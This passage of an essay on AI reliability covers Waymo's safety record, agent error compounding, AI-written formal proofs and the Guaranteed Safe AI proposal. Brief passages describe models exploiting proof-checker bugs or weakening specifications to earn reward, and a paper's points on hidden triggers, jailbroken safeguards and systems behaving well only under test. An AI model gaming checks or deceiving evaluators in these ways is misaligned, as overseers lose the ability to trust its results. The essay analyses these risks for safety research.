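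There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo does not publish a separate count, because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison, but its figure for serious injuries includes any deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were required, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million.

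The record falls even further short of the aircraft target. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles takes about 11 million hours. If the cars had never failed in that time, the rule of three would support an upper limit of about one failure in 3.6 million hours, compared with the flight software target of one in ten billion hours.

Waymo also pools the miles from all its software releases, since splitting them up would leave too few for each. The figures therefore cover a series of releases, of which only the latest is still on the road, so Boiten's complaint about retraining applies here. Before each release, Waymo justifies it with a safety case, a structured argument supported by tests and simulation, rather than with the crash record. It uses the crash figures afterwards to check whether the process worked.

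### The freeway ban

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On Highway 280 in San Francisco, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department's reason as "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", which had continued despite corrective measures. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The company then stopped freeway rides in every city that had them. This was its second halt of the year over freeway safety, according to Potter's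 *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

None of this could have changed the 82 per cent figure. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where the company has driven relatively few miles, and it counts only crashes, so it would not include a car that entered a closure without hitting anything.

Including such places in the average might not have revealed the problem either. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs through a construction zone, and Waymo's cars are a hundred times as likely to have an injury crash there as elsewhere. Their rate in those zones would be about 67 injury crashes per million miles, nearly eighteen times the human average for all streets. Yet their overall rate would rise by only 1 per cent, from 0.67 to about 0.68.

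The three cars that entered the closure run the same software, so they share its faults. A fallback controller could have stopped them only if something in each car had recognised the closure first.

The ban restricts the conditions in which the cars may drive, which is a sensible response to evidence of this kind. Waymo can keep operating on city streets, where it has a long and good record. On freeways, it has to show that it has fixed a specific fault, and its record elsewhere is not evidence of that.

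### Many steps in a row

A driverless car can make a small mistake and recover a second later. A software agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task through a long series of actions, may not be so lucky. If it edits the wrong file at step 12, everything it does afterwards may be wasted. When every step must be right, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing s steps is

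pˢ.

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99 has about a 0.37 chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. To complete a million steps 90 per cent of the time, it needs an error rate of no more than about one in ten million per step. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take about 28 million single-step trials without a mistake, which is 28 times the number of steps in the task.

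This is a pessimistic model, since an agent that runs its own code and sees an error message can often fix the mistake. In practice, though, performance does fall as tasks get longer. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but was only about a fifth as long if the model had to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

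If a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, its horizon for 99 per cent success is one sixty-ninth of its horizon for 50 per cent. If the horizon keeps doubling every seven months, a task that the model completes half the time now will reach 99 per cent success in about three and a half years. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate takes about two more years, so reaching one failure in a billion takes about seventeen years in total. The assumption of a constant failure rate is probably too optimistic, because it implies an 80 per cent horizon about a third as long as the 50 per cent one, whereas METR measured a fifth. Faster progress would shorten all these times in proportion. Better models do become more reliable at a fixed task, but very high reliability would still come long after the first successes.

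### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid compounding errors without using a better model. They tested their method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, leading models working alone managed five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, but failed almost completely with more.

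The team's system, MAKER, assigns each move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. The copy receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns one move and the resulting position, and both go to the next copy, so no copy has to track a long history. In the team's tests, the error rate per move stayed about the same regardless of the number of disks.

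Several copies work on each move, and the system takes votes until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

To see why, take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins by k votes, and swap the right and wrong votes. The wrong answer now wins by k, and the original sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. Every such pair has the same ratio, so the odds that the right answer wins the contest are also (p/(1 − p))ᵏ.

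Requiring the winning answer to lead by a few votes greatly improves reliability. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, roughly the rate the team saw, a single vote per move gives practically no chance of completing the puzzle. A required lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35 per cent, and a lead of three raises it to about 99.9 per cent. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

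The steps have to be small, however. If one copy had to produce 1,000 moves at a time with a 1 per cent error rate per move, only about one attempt in 23,000 would be free of errors, and the system would hardly ever have two correct answers to compare.

With k = 3, MAKER solved the puzzle without an error, but the task was unusually favorable. The puzzle divides into more than a million nearly identical steps, the prompt supplies the strategy, and a short conventional program could produce the whole solution. Meyerson and colleagues chose it for that reason, so that they could test carrying out a plan separately from devising one. They say the central open question is whether important problems can be divided into steps this small. In a first attempt at having models divide the problem themselves, the models succeeded at multiplying five-digit and six-digit numbers.

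### When the voters share a mistake

The voting formula assumes that the copies' errors are independent and that no step is much harder than the rest. If the model is wrong 60 per cent of the time on a particular move, more voting makes failure more likely. The right answer wins only 23 per cent of the time when an answer needs a lead of three votes, and less than 2 per cent of the time when it needs a lead of ten. One such move in a million is enough to ruin the run.

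Before the main experiment, the team checked for shared errors by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves. It got none of them wrong both times. That was encouraging, but by the rule of three, the full puzzle could still contain as many as about 300 repeated errors.

Some errors were shared between votes. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. They were both wrong on many more when the system accepted long, rambling answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) were wrong about 10 per cent of the time. MAKER therefore discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the format, and asked again. This removed some of the shared errors, but not all.

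Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. The model receives each peg as a list of disks from bottom to top, and on this move several copies of the model read one list from the wrong end. They treated disk 14 as the top disk when disk 2 was, so they put disk 13 there, which the rules forbid. The right answer won, perhaps with some luck. Some of the mistaken copies wrote the resulting position differently from others, so the system counted the same wrong move as two candidates and split its votes.

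The successful run is weak evidence about the next one. A million moves without an error is consistent with an error rate after voting as high as about three per million, and at that rate another run would succeed only 5 per cent of the time. The figure of 99.9 per cent comes from the formula, which assumes independence.

Engineers faced this difficulty long before language models. In the 1980s, some hoped to make flight software reliable by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million executions. Two versions would fail together about once in 100 million hours if the failures were independent, but the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours if they were not.

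John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program, each written by a different person, on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Copies of one language model have the same weights, so there is less reason to expect their errors to be independent. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each copy or using a mixture of models, which should help, though how much is unknown.

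Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute the claim that two software versions fail independently, but cannot establish it at the level of reliability aircraft need. If the two versions fail together once in ten million hours, engineers could run them for a hundred years and most likely never see it happen.

Voting compares answers only with one another. A few lines of ordinary code that checked moves against the rules would have immediately rejected placing disk 13 on top of disk 2 at move 10,241, no matter how many copies had voted for it.

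## Software proved correct by AI and a trusted checker

A trusted proof checker needs more code than a program that checks moves in the Towers of Hanoi, but it is small enough for people to read and test. It rejects any proof with an invalid step, so the proofs it accepts are guaranteed to be valid even if the language model that wrote them often makes mistakes.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing proofs one of the best applications for language models because if a model hallucinates, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. The model can fail most of the time and still be useful. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, attempted 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved 9. It failed on more than 97 per cent of them, but those failures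 don't make the nine proofs less reliable. Such a system resembles a language model that abstains whenever it cannot prove its answer.

### What the checker verifies

Take a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers:

max(a, b) = b if a < b, and a otherwise.

The specification is that, for all whole numbers a and b,

max(a, b) ≥ a, max(a, b) ≥ b, and max(a, b) equals a or b.

The proof has two cases. If a < b, the function returns b, which is at least a because a < b, is at least b because every number is at least itself, and is one of the two inputs. If a is not less than b, the function returns a, and the same three points follow in the same way. The model finds this argument and writes it in a formal language, so the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from a rule and that the two cases cover every possibility. The proof covers all pairs of numbers, which testing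 could not do.

Suppose the model reverses the comparison, so that the function returns the smaller number. For a = 2 and b = 1 it returns 1, which is not at least 2. No valid proof exists, so every attempt fails, and the model can use the point of failure to find the faulty case. Trying to prove a program correct is therefore a good way to find its bugs.

The checker cannot determine whether the specification is the one people wanted. If the programmer allows no negative numbers but forgets the last requirement, a function that returns a + b also meets the specification, since the sum is at least as large as either number. The checker would correctly accept a proof of this.

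Turing's argument is no obstacle here, because developers want a proof about one program at a time and can rewrite a program whose proof is too hard to find.

### Turning tests into proofs

Until recently, people wrote these proofs by hand, and few projects could afford them. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), proving its 8,700 lines of code correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years.

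In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a much larger project with Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

The team converted existing fuzz tests into 123 specifications to prove. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already used these tests on the libraries, feeding them enormous numbers of random or altered inputs and watching for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that hands the input to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that each proof establishes that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a failed assertion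 or a memory-safety error. An assertion is a condition that the programmer expects always to hold. A memory-safety error is an access to memory that the program should not touch, and many attacks depend on one. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could test only a negligible fraction of them.

The proofs are about the compiled machine code, not the source code, so they hold even if the compiler has bugs. A program of 18,000 instructions has about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). OpenNET and Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, put the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes of a billion.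 Even the lower figure would represent 18,000 person-years of work at the seL4 team's pace. But that comparison overstates the AI's achievement, because lines are a poor measure of work and the seL4 team proved something much stronger, namely that the code does exactly what its specification requires.

According to OpenNET, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow (a memory-safety error) in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. These discoveries are good evidence that the proofs rule out real errors, because checking code against a specification that allowed any behavior would not have revealed bugs.

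The guarantee covers only the chosen entry points, and it holds only within a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, an open processor design. Most laptops and servers use x86 processors. The library compiles to different instructions on x86, so it needs a different proof there. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof of this kind for an ordinary x86 program under Linux.

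Freedom from crashes is also a weak specification. A decompression library that always returned an empty file would meet it. For zlib, a compression program in the Linux kernel, Claude proved the stronger property that the code conforms to the published standard for the format. That standard had existed for decades, and few programs have one so precise.

### Signal and Fermat

Encryption is one of the fields in which correct behaviour can be stated precisely. In November 2026 Google DeepMind applied its AlphaProof Code system to Signal, a messaging app that encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that the system's agents wrote over three million lines of proof to verify the core protections down to the machine instructions. The proof covers a small program, built for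 the purpose, that sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that this leaves out much of Signal's code library.

Human experts decided what the agents should prove. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) describes how they also tested whether the specification was strong enough. The team put two bugs that Signal had already fixed back into a separate copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved that the copy was insecure. This test is sensible because a specification that let known bugs through would probably let unknown ones through too. However, the test can't show that the specification would catch every kind of bug.

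Mathematics better illustrates how long a chain of reasoning a checker can verify. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected that translating it into a form a computer could check would take years. Claude did it in 11 days in 2026. Anthropic reports that the result has 13 million lines of Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs, and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. It is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Claude's agents produced about six billion tokens of output in the process.

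Without a checker, a chain of 29,500 intermediate theorems would almost certainly contain an error. If each theorem had a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were right would be about one in seven trillion. With a checker, an agent that makes an error has to try again, so errors slow the work but do not accumulate.

### What people still have to trust

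Invalid proofs can get past a trusted checker, although Kleppmann describes the checker as a small amount of code that is itself verified, which makes this virtually impossible. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits produced a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepted. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that it used a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, which Lean's developers have since repaired. An honest author is unlikely to hit on such a bug by accident, but a model that earns reward whenever the checker accepts a proof might well find one.

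The usual remedy is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people. Slides from Lean (2026) note that disagreement between independent checkers reveals bugs that neither would catch alone. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, passed six checkers in November 2026, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to doubt that the six checks are independent, since separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. But a false proof would pass only if all six checkers accepted the same false step, and each checker is small enough for experts to examine.

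A verified program also relies on code that nobody has verified. A developer writing at kirancodes.me had Claude attack a compression library that was written in Lean and proved correct. After about 105 million test runs, Claude had found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program needs to run. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) adds that the library's own code had no memory errors and that both bugs Claude found lay outside what the proofs covered, so the proofs held but could not rule out a crash.

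Announcements tend to blur such boundaries. In October 2025, two companies said they would formally verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Gunton (2026) later had to explain, in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, how the system could contain a bug and which parts the proofs had covered. Keles would like people to name the properties they have verified instead of speaking of "formally verified software".

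### Proofs of the wrong statement

The main objection to this approach is that a proof is of little use if its specification is wrong. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) distinguish two possible faults. The formal model may not match the real program, and the specification may not express what people want. If a language model writes the formal model, the specification and the proof, either fault can go unnoticed.

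As an example of the first, they describe a request to Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft method to keep copies of its data in agreement. Claude returned roughly the model in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Proving facts about the compiled program avoids this problem, because the proof then covers the code that runs.

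The second fault is harder to avoid. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from a test in which systems had to translate a deliberately false claim into Lean, that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). One system translated it correctly except that it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A similar problem appeared in several hundred AI-written mathematical research papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files did not state the theorem that their paper claimed. The proofs in those files may all be valid.

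People make these mistakes too. CLEVER is a test of 161 short programming exercises in English, each with a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. An AI system must write its own specification, prove it equivalent to the reference, then write the program and prove that it meets the reference. For *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI agents on all the exercises and asked them to report anything that made a task impossible. The audit found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the 161 entries. CLEVER's creators reviewed the findings one by one and accepted them all.

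Many of the reference specifications were too weak, for instance because they did not specify what the program should do with inputs outside the intended range. In 13 other exercises the reference was defensible, but so was a different reading of the English. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write a specification for every admissible reading of 105 exercises, and only 15 of the resulting 290 specifications matched a reference. A programmer might solve one of these exercises in a few minutes, and specifications for a hospital's record system would presumably have more of these problems.

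Proving had meanwhile become the easy part. In the original 2025 evaluation, one of the 161 exercises was completed from start to finish. Under the same rules, the agents in the audit completed up to 59, and they completed up to 96 per cent of the exercises whose specification and other fixed parts were sound.

People should settle the specification before an agent starts on the proof, and they should be able to read it. The evidence that models can write specifications themselves is mixed. The best agent wrote valid ones for 98.8 per cent of the CLEVER exercises, though agents judged the validity and Sosso and colleagues only inspected their verdicts. Tolmach and Klaus cite less encouraging results, including a study in which Lean accepted 89.5 per cent of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original. An agent rewarded for finishing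 proofs also gains from weakening the statement it has to prove. Settling the statement was simple for Fermat's Last Theorem, because Mathlib already contained it and a student can read it in a minute. A separate program confirmed that the 13 million lines ended in that same statement.

### The older case against program proof

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the classic case against verifying software in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read its proof, argued about it, simplified it and used it in their own work, not because the proof is a flawless chain of logic. Nobody would do that for the proof of a program, they said, because such proofs are long and dull. They imagined a programmer who comes back after several hours to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED",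 and asked why this should persuade anybody. They added that specifications of real programs are also long and complicated, and that every change to a program may require a new proof.

Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that the social process of checking proofs can find serious errors. He announced the proof in 1993, and two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him a year to close. But the gap was a faulty step, which a software checker is built to detect, and the software checks line 20,000 or line 13 million as thoroughly as the first. The objection that proofs must be redone when programs change is also much weaker now that a model can redo a proof in days.

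The argument is stronger against specifications. Mathematicians have discussed Fermat's statement for more than three centuries and nobody doubts what it means, but a specification that an agent wrote last week has no such history. Keles observes that people trusted earlier verified systems such as seL4 because experts had reviewed them and built on them for years, and that even these had bugs. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, and the number of people able to review specifications has certainly not grown as much. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, notes that coding agents now leave people with programs they don't understand either. Reading the code is therefore no longer the safe alternative that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis could take for granted in 1979.

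The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different difficulty in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof concerns abstract objects such as algorithms, while a running program is a physical process. Chips can overheat or have design faults, so no proof can establish with certainty what a computer will do. Several computer scientists protested that nobody in the field had claimed otherwise.

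Fetzer was right that a proof cannot make a program's behavior on a real machine certain, but every guarantee rests on assumptions. A proof is useful if the questions it leaves open are easier than the one it settles. Engineers can test whether a processor carries out its instructions correctly once for all the programs that will run on it, and millions of users test it every day. The proofs for the libraries and Signal's test program are at the level of those instructions, so they rest on fewer assumptions than proofs about source code would.

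### Where a checker has nothing to check

Compilers, file formats, encryption and mathematics suit this arrangement because people can write down what counts as correct, and a computer can check for it using only the program or proof. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which has a clear function, and a user interface to the car's seat, whose quality no formula defines.

The method fails for medical diagnosis for another reason. It is easy to specify that the system should name the patient's disease, but the checker has only the patient's record, and the disease does not follow from it by logic. A proof would need premises such as "everyone with these symptoms has this disease", which are rarely true and which no checker can verify. People may not agree on whether a piece of advice was good, even afterwards. Driving depends on sensors and on what other people on the road will do.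 Proposals to specify harm in the physical world, such as Guaranteed Safe AI, first need a model of that world.

Part of such a task may still be checkable. For example, a program can confirm that a prescribed dose is below the maximum for the patient's weight, regardless of which model suggested it. This check doesn't guarantee that the patient needed the drug.

For tasks with a good specification, these projects refute the claim that present methods cannot yield guarantees. Large neural networks of the kind Boiten calls unmanageable produced the proofs, without any new way of learning. His criticism of the networks themselves still holds, since checking Claude's proofs does not help anyone understand Claude, and he did allow for systems whose other parts reliably catch the errors. Unlike the collision-avoidance networks, whose own weights were the subject of the proof, the model here finishes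 its work before the software goes into service. If a model has to act while the system is running, the checker must judge each answer as it comes, and rejecting one does not produce a better one. A car approaching a pedestrian needs a fallback within a fraction of a second and cannot wait eleven days for the next attempt, as a mathematician can.

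## Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to prove safety against a world model

The proofs that Claude and AlphaProof Code wrote cover what programs compute, but much of the harm that people fear from AI would happen outside the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending proofs to the physical world. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI; the physicist Max Tegmark; Clark Barrett, who helped build Reluplex; and Christian Szegedy, who reported adversarial examples in 2013.

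"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls an AI system guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and outsiders can audit this evidence.

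Without a world model, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, as the proofs about the collision-avoidance networks did. Proving a claim about outcomes, such as that the aircraft never collide, also requires equations for how aircraft move.

The verifier may examine the AI system itself or only its output. In the second case, the AI proposes a plan or a control program, which takes effect only if the verifier approves it. This means nobody has to understand the network that made the proposal.

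### A tank that cannot overflow

Suppose an AI system has to write the control program for the valve on a tank that holds 100 units of liquid. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100. According to the world model, between 0 and 2 units flow in each minute, the flow stops at most 4 minutes after the valve receives the command to close, and no liquid enters any other way. The AI proposes a program that sends the command when the level reaches 90.

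Until then the level is at most 90. Over the next 4 minutes it rises by at most 2 × 4 = 8 units, and then the flow stops. The level never exceeds 98, so the program meets the specification.

A verifier would want this argument in a form that a small program can check. Let h be the level and c the number of minutes since the command, and define

V = h + 2(4 − c).

When the command is given, V is at most 90 + 8 = 98. Each minute, h rises by at most 2 while the other term falls by exactly 2, so V cannot increase. Until the flow stops, the other term is never negative, so h is at most V, which is at most 98. Engineers call a formula like V a barrier certificate. Finding one for a complicated system can take a long search, but checking it is usually much quicker.

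The world model allows any inflow between 0 and 2 instead of predicting a single value, and the proof covers the whole range. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people the same way, because no one can predict their behaviour accurately. A model for a driverless car might let each pedestrian walk in any direction at any speed up to some maximum. But a car that has to be safe whatever the pedestrians do could hardly drive past a crowded pavement.

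If a contractor fits a larger pump and the inflow reaches 3 units a minute, the level can rise by 12 after the command, to 102, and overflow the tank. The proof is still valid, because it covers only inflows of up to 2.

The same calculation gives the model's margin for error. The tank is safe as long as the inflow multiplied by the delay is at most 10, so with a 4-minute delay the design tolerates an inflow of 2.5 units a minute. To allow for 3, the program would have to send the command at 88, which leaves a little more of the tank unused. Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that check for signs that the world model is wrong while the system is running, and a trustworthy backup that can take over. If a flow meter shows an inflow of 3 when the level is 80, the backup can immediately command the valve to close, and the level stops at 92 or below, though this guarantee assumes that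 the flow meter works.

### Grades of assurance

The proposal covers a range of methods. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of its three components on a separate scale, by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Level 3 on one scale does not correspond to level 3 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
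| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges follow their intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Rules in ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are easy to express | Tests that fill in templates at random |
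| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Logical formulas that use neural networks to recognise some concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formulas that AI assembles from parts and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
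| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the chance of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The tank's proof is at level 10 and its specification at level 3. Its world model is probably at level 3 too, since an engineer can audit it but nobody has derived it from the laws of physics.

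Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, but their formal definition also admits level 6, where the verifier produces an estimate that approaches the true bound on the chance of harm as computing time grows. At any given moment, such an estimate may be wrong by an unknown amount, so it provides no guarantee.

For most of the real world, people cannot write the world model by hand. One suggestion is to have language models write it as a program that experts can read. Another is to learn many candidate models from data and weigh them by how well they explain that data, so that the system stays uncertain in unfamiliar situations. Bengio has since developed this second idea into his own proposal for a learner that explains the world without acting in it. Weighing every candidate exactly takes too much computation, so any practical version has to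 approximate, and a guarantee must also bound the approximation error.

The prospects for proving safety vary widely across the paper's eight worked examples. The specification for translating a program from C to Rust is clear, because the new program must do what the old one did and avoid certain kinds of security flaw. At the other extreme, the specification for a medical agent requires it to "precisely diagnose diseases", and no verifier can prove that it has done so when the symptoms fit several diseases. Another example is an AI system meant to stabilise the climate.

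### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues agree that tests find faults, but deny that passing them can justify high confidence in a system that could do great damage. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Attackers search for inputs that the testers missed, and may search better. A dishonest developer can also plant a hidden trigger in a network, and testers have practically no chance of detecting it unless they know what it is.

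A capable system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then, so even accurate test results would not show how it behaves in use. Even with an honest system, the data may change. For example, people may drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they are used to them, and powerful AI will create situations nobody has seen before. The paper therefore argues that developers should assume distribution shift will happen.

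*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* slightly overstates what testing can show. It says that if a car drives a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car with exactly that rate would have a 37 per cent chance of completing the million miles without a failure. By the rule of three, the test supports an upper limit of about three failures per million miles at 95 per cent confidence.

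"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports the paper's main point, since an engineer who knows why a bridge stands can calculate how it will respond to an untried load. However, that calculation still depends on the strength of steel, which engineers learn from tests.

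The same is true of a world model. Somebody has to measure the inflow to the tank, or look up the capacity of the pump, and the measurement may not hold next year. With a proof, people have to test the assumptions in the model instead of the AI system. This helps a lot with the tank, because testing a pump and a valve is easier than anticipating everything a control program might do. It helps much less with a system that deals with people, because the model would be at least as hard to test as the system.

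### Whether anyone can model the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that the real world does not fit into the kind of symbolic rules a proof requires. He says that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of such rules, and that even if they did, no one could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive a strong guarantee.

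A commenter defending the proposal replied, citing the physicist Sean Carroll, that physicists do have a complete formal account of the laws governing everyday matter. The commenter added that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems that can be verified.

The point about design is good, but the point about physics does not help much with biology. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Those facts have to come from data. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest for medicine and weakest for machines that people built.

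Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers of their own. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that a plan is safe for n steps according to the model, then the plan is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a million and a plan of 1,000 steps, that is about 99.9 per cent. The formula is correct, but the guarantee requires a very accurate model. For the chance of failure over 1,000 steps to meet the engineers' baseline of one in a billion, ε would have to be about one in a trillion. Supporting that figure by observation alone would take three trillion steps without an error. Engineers can do better where they know the mechanism. For example, the diameter of a pipe and the pressure behind it limit the flow, regardless of how long anyone has observed it.

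Their next answer is that an AI system could only be a serious danger if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if this is possible, accurate world models must be possible too. But a safety proof needs a more complete model than a harmful plan does. The proof has to cover everything that might happen, while the plan has to work in only one way, and the system can correct it as events unfold. The knowledge behind the plan may also be in a network that nobody can read, which would make it a level 1 world model.

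Finally, they point out that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. They are right, and this helps a regulator, who can dispute "at most 2 units a minute" but not a billion weights. But different approaches need different beliefs. Waymo's crash record supports a claim about next month if the streets stay roughly as they are, and nobody has to describe how pedestrians behave. That claim is weaker than one supported by a proof, but it rests on an assumption that is easier to believe.

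### Whether anyone can define harm

The specification for the tank is a single inequality, but nobody knows how to write a specification that rules out harmful advice from a chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Whether advice does harm depends on the circumstances of the person who follows it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. People also disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

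Developers could use something measurable in place of harm, but a capable system may then satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, if a hospital's specification required that patients' recorded pain not rise, a plan to stop recording pain would meet it.

One reply is to specify less. The paper lists modest targets such as a computer that no one can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in certain places, and DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens. Another comment on Dickson's essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes the same point, that the proposal he criticised dealt with narrow questions about DNA synthesis rather than everything about human biology.

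What can be proved depends on how the specification is worded. A machine can compare each order with a list of known pathogens, and a proof could show that it never synthesizes anything on the list. That proof is possible because the specification leaves out new pathogens. The paper's fuller version would require the machine to reject any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen. For a sequence that nobody has studied, that depends on what it would do in a living body, so the verifier would need a model that relates molecules to disease.

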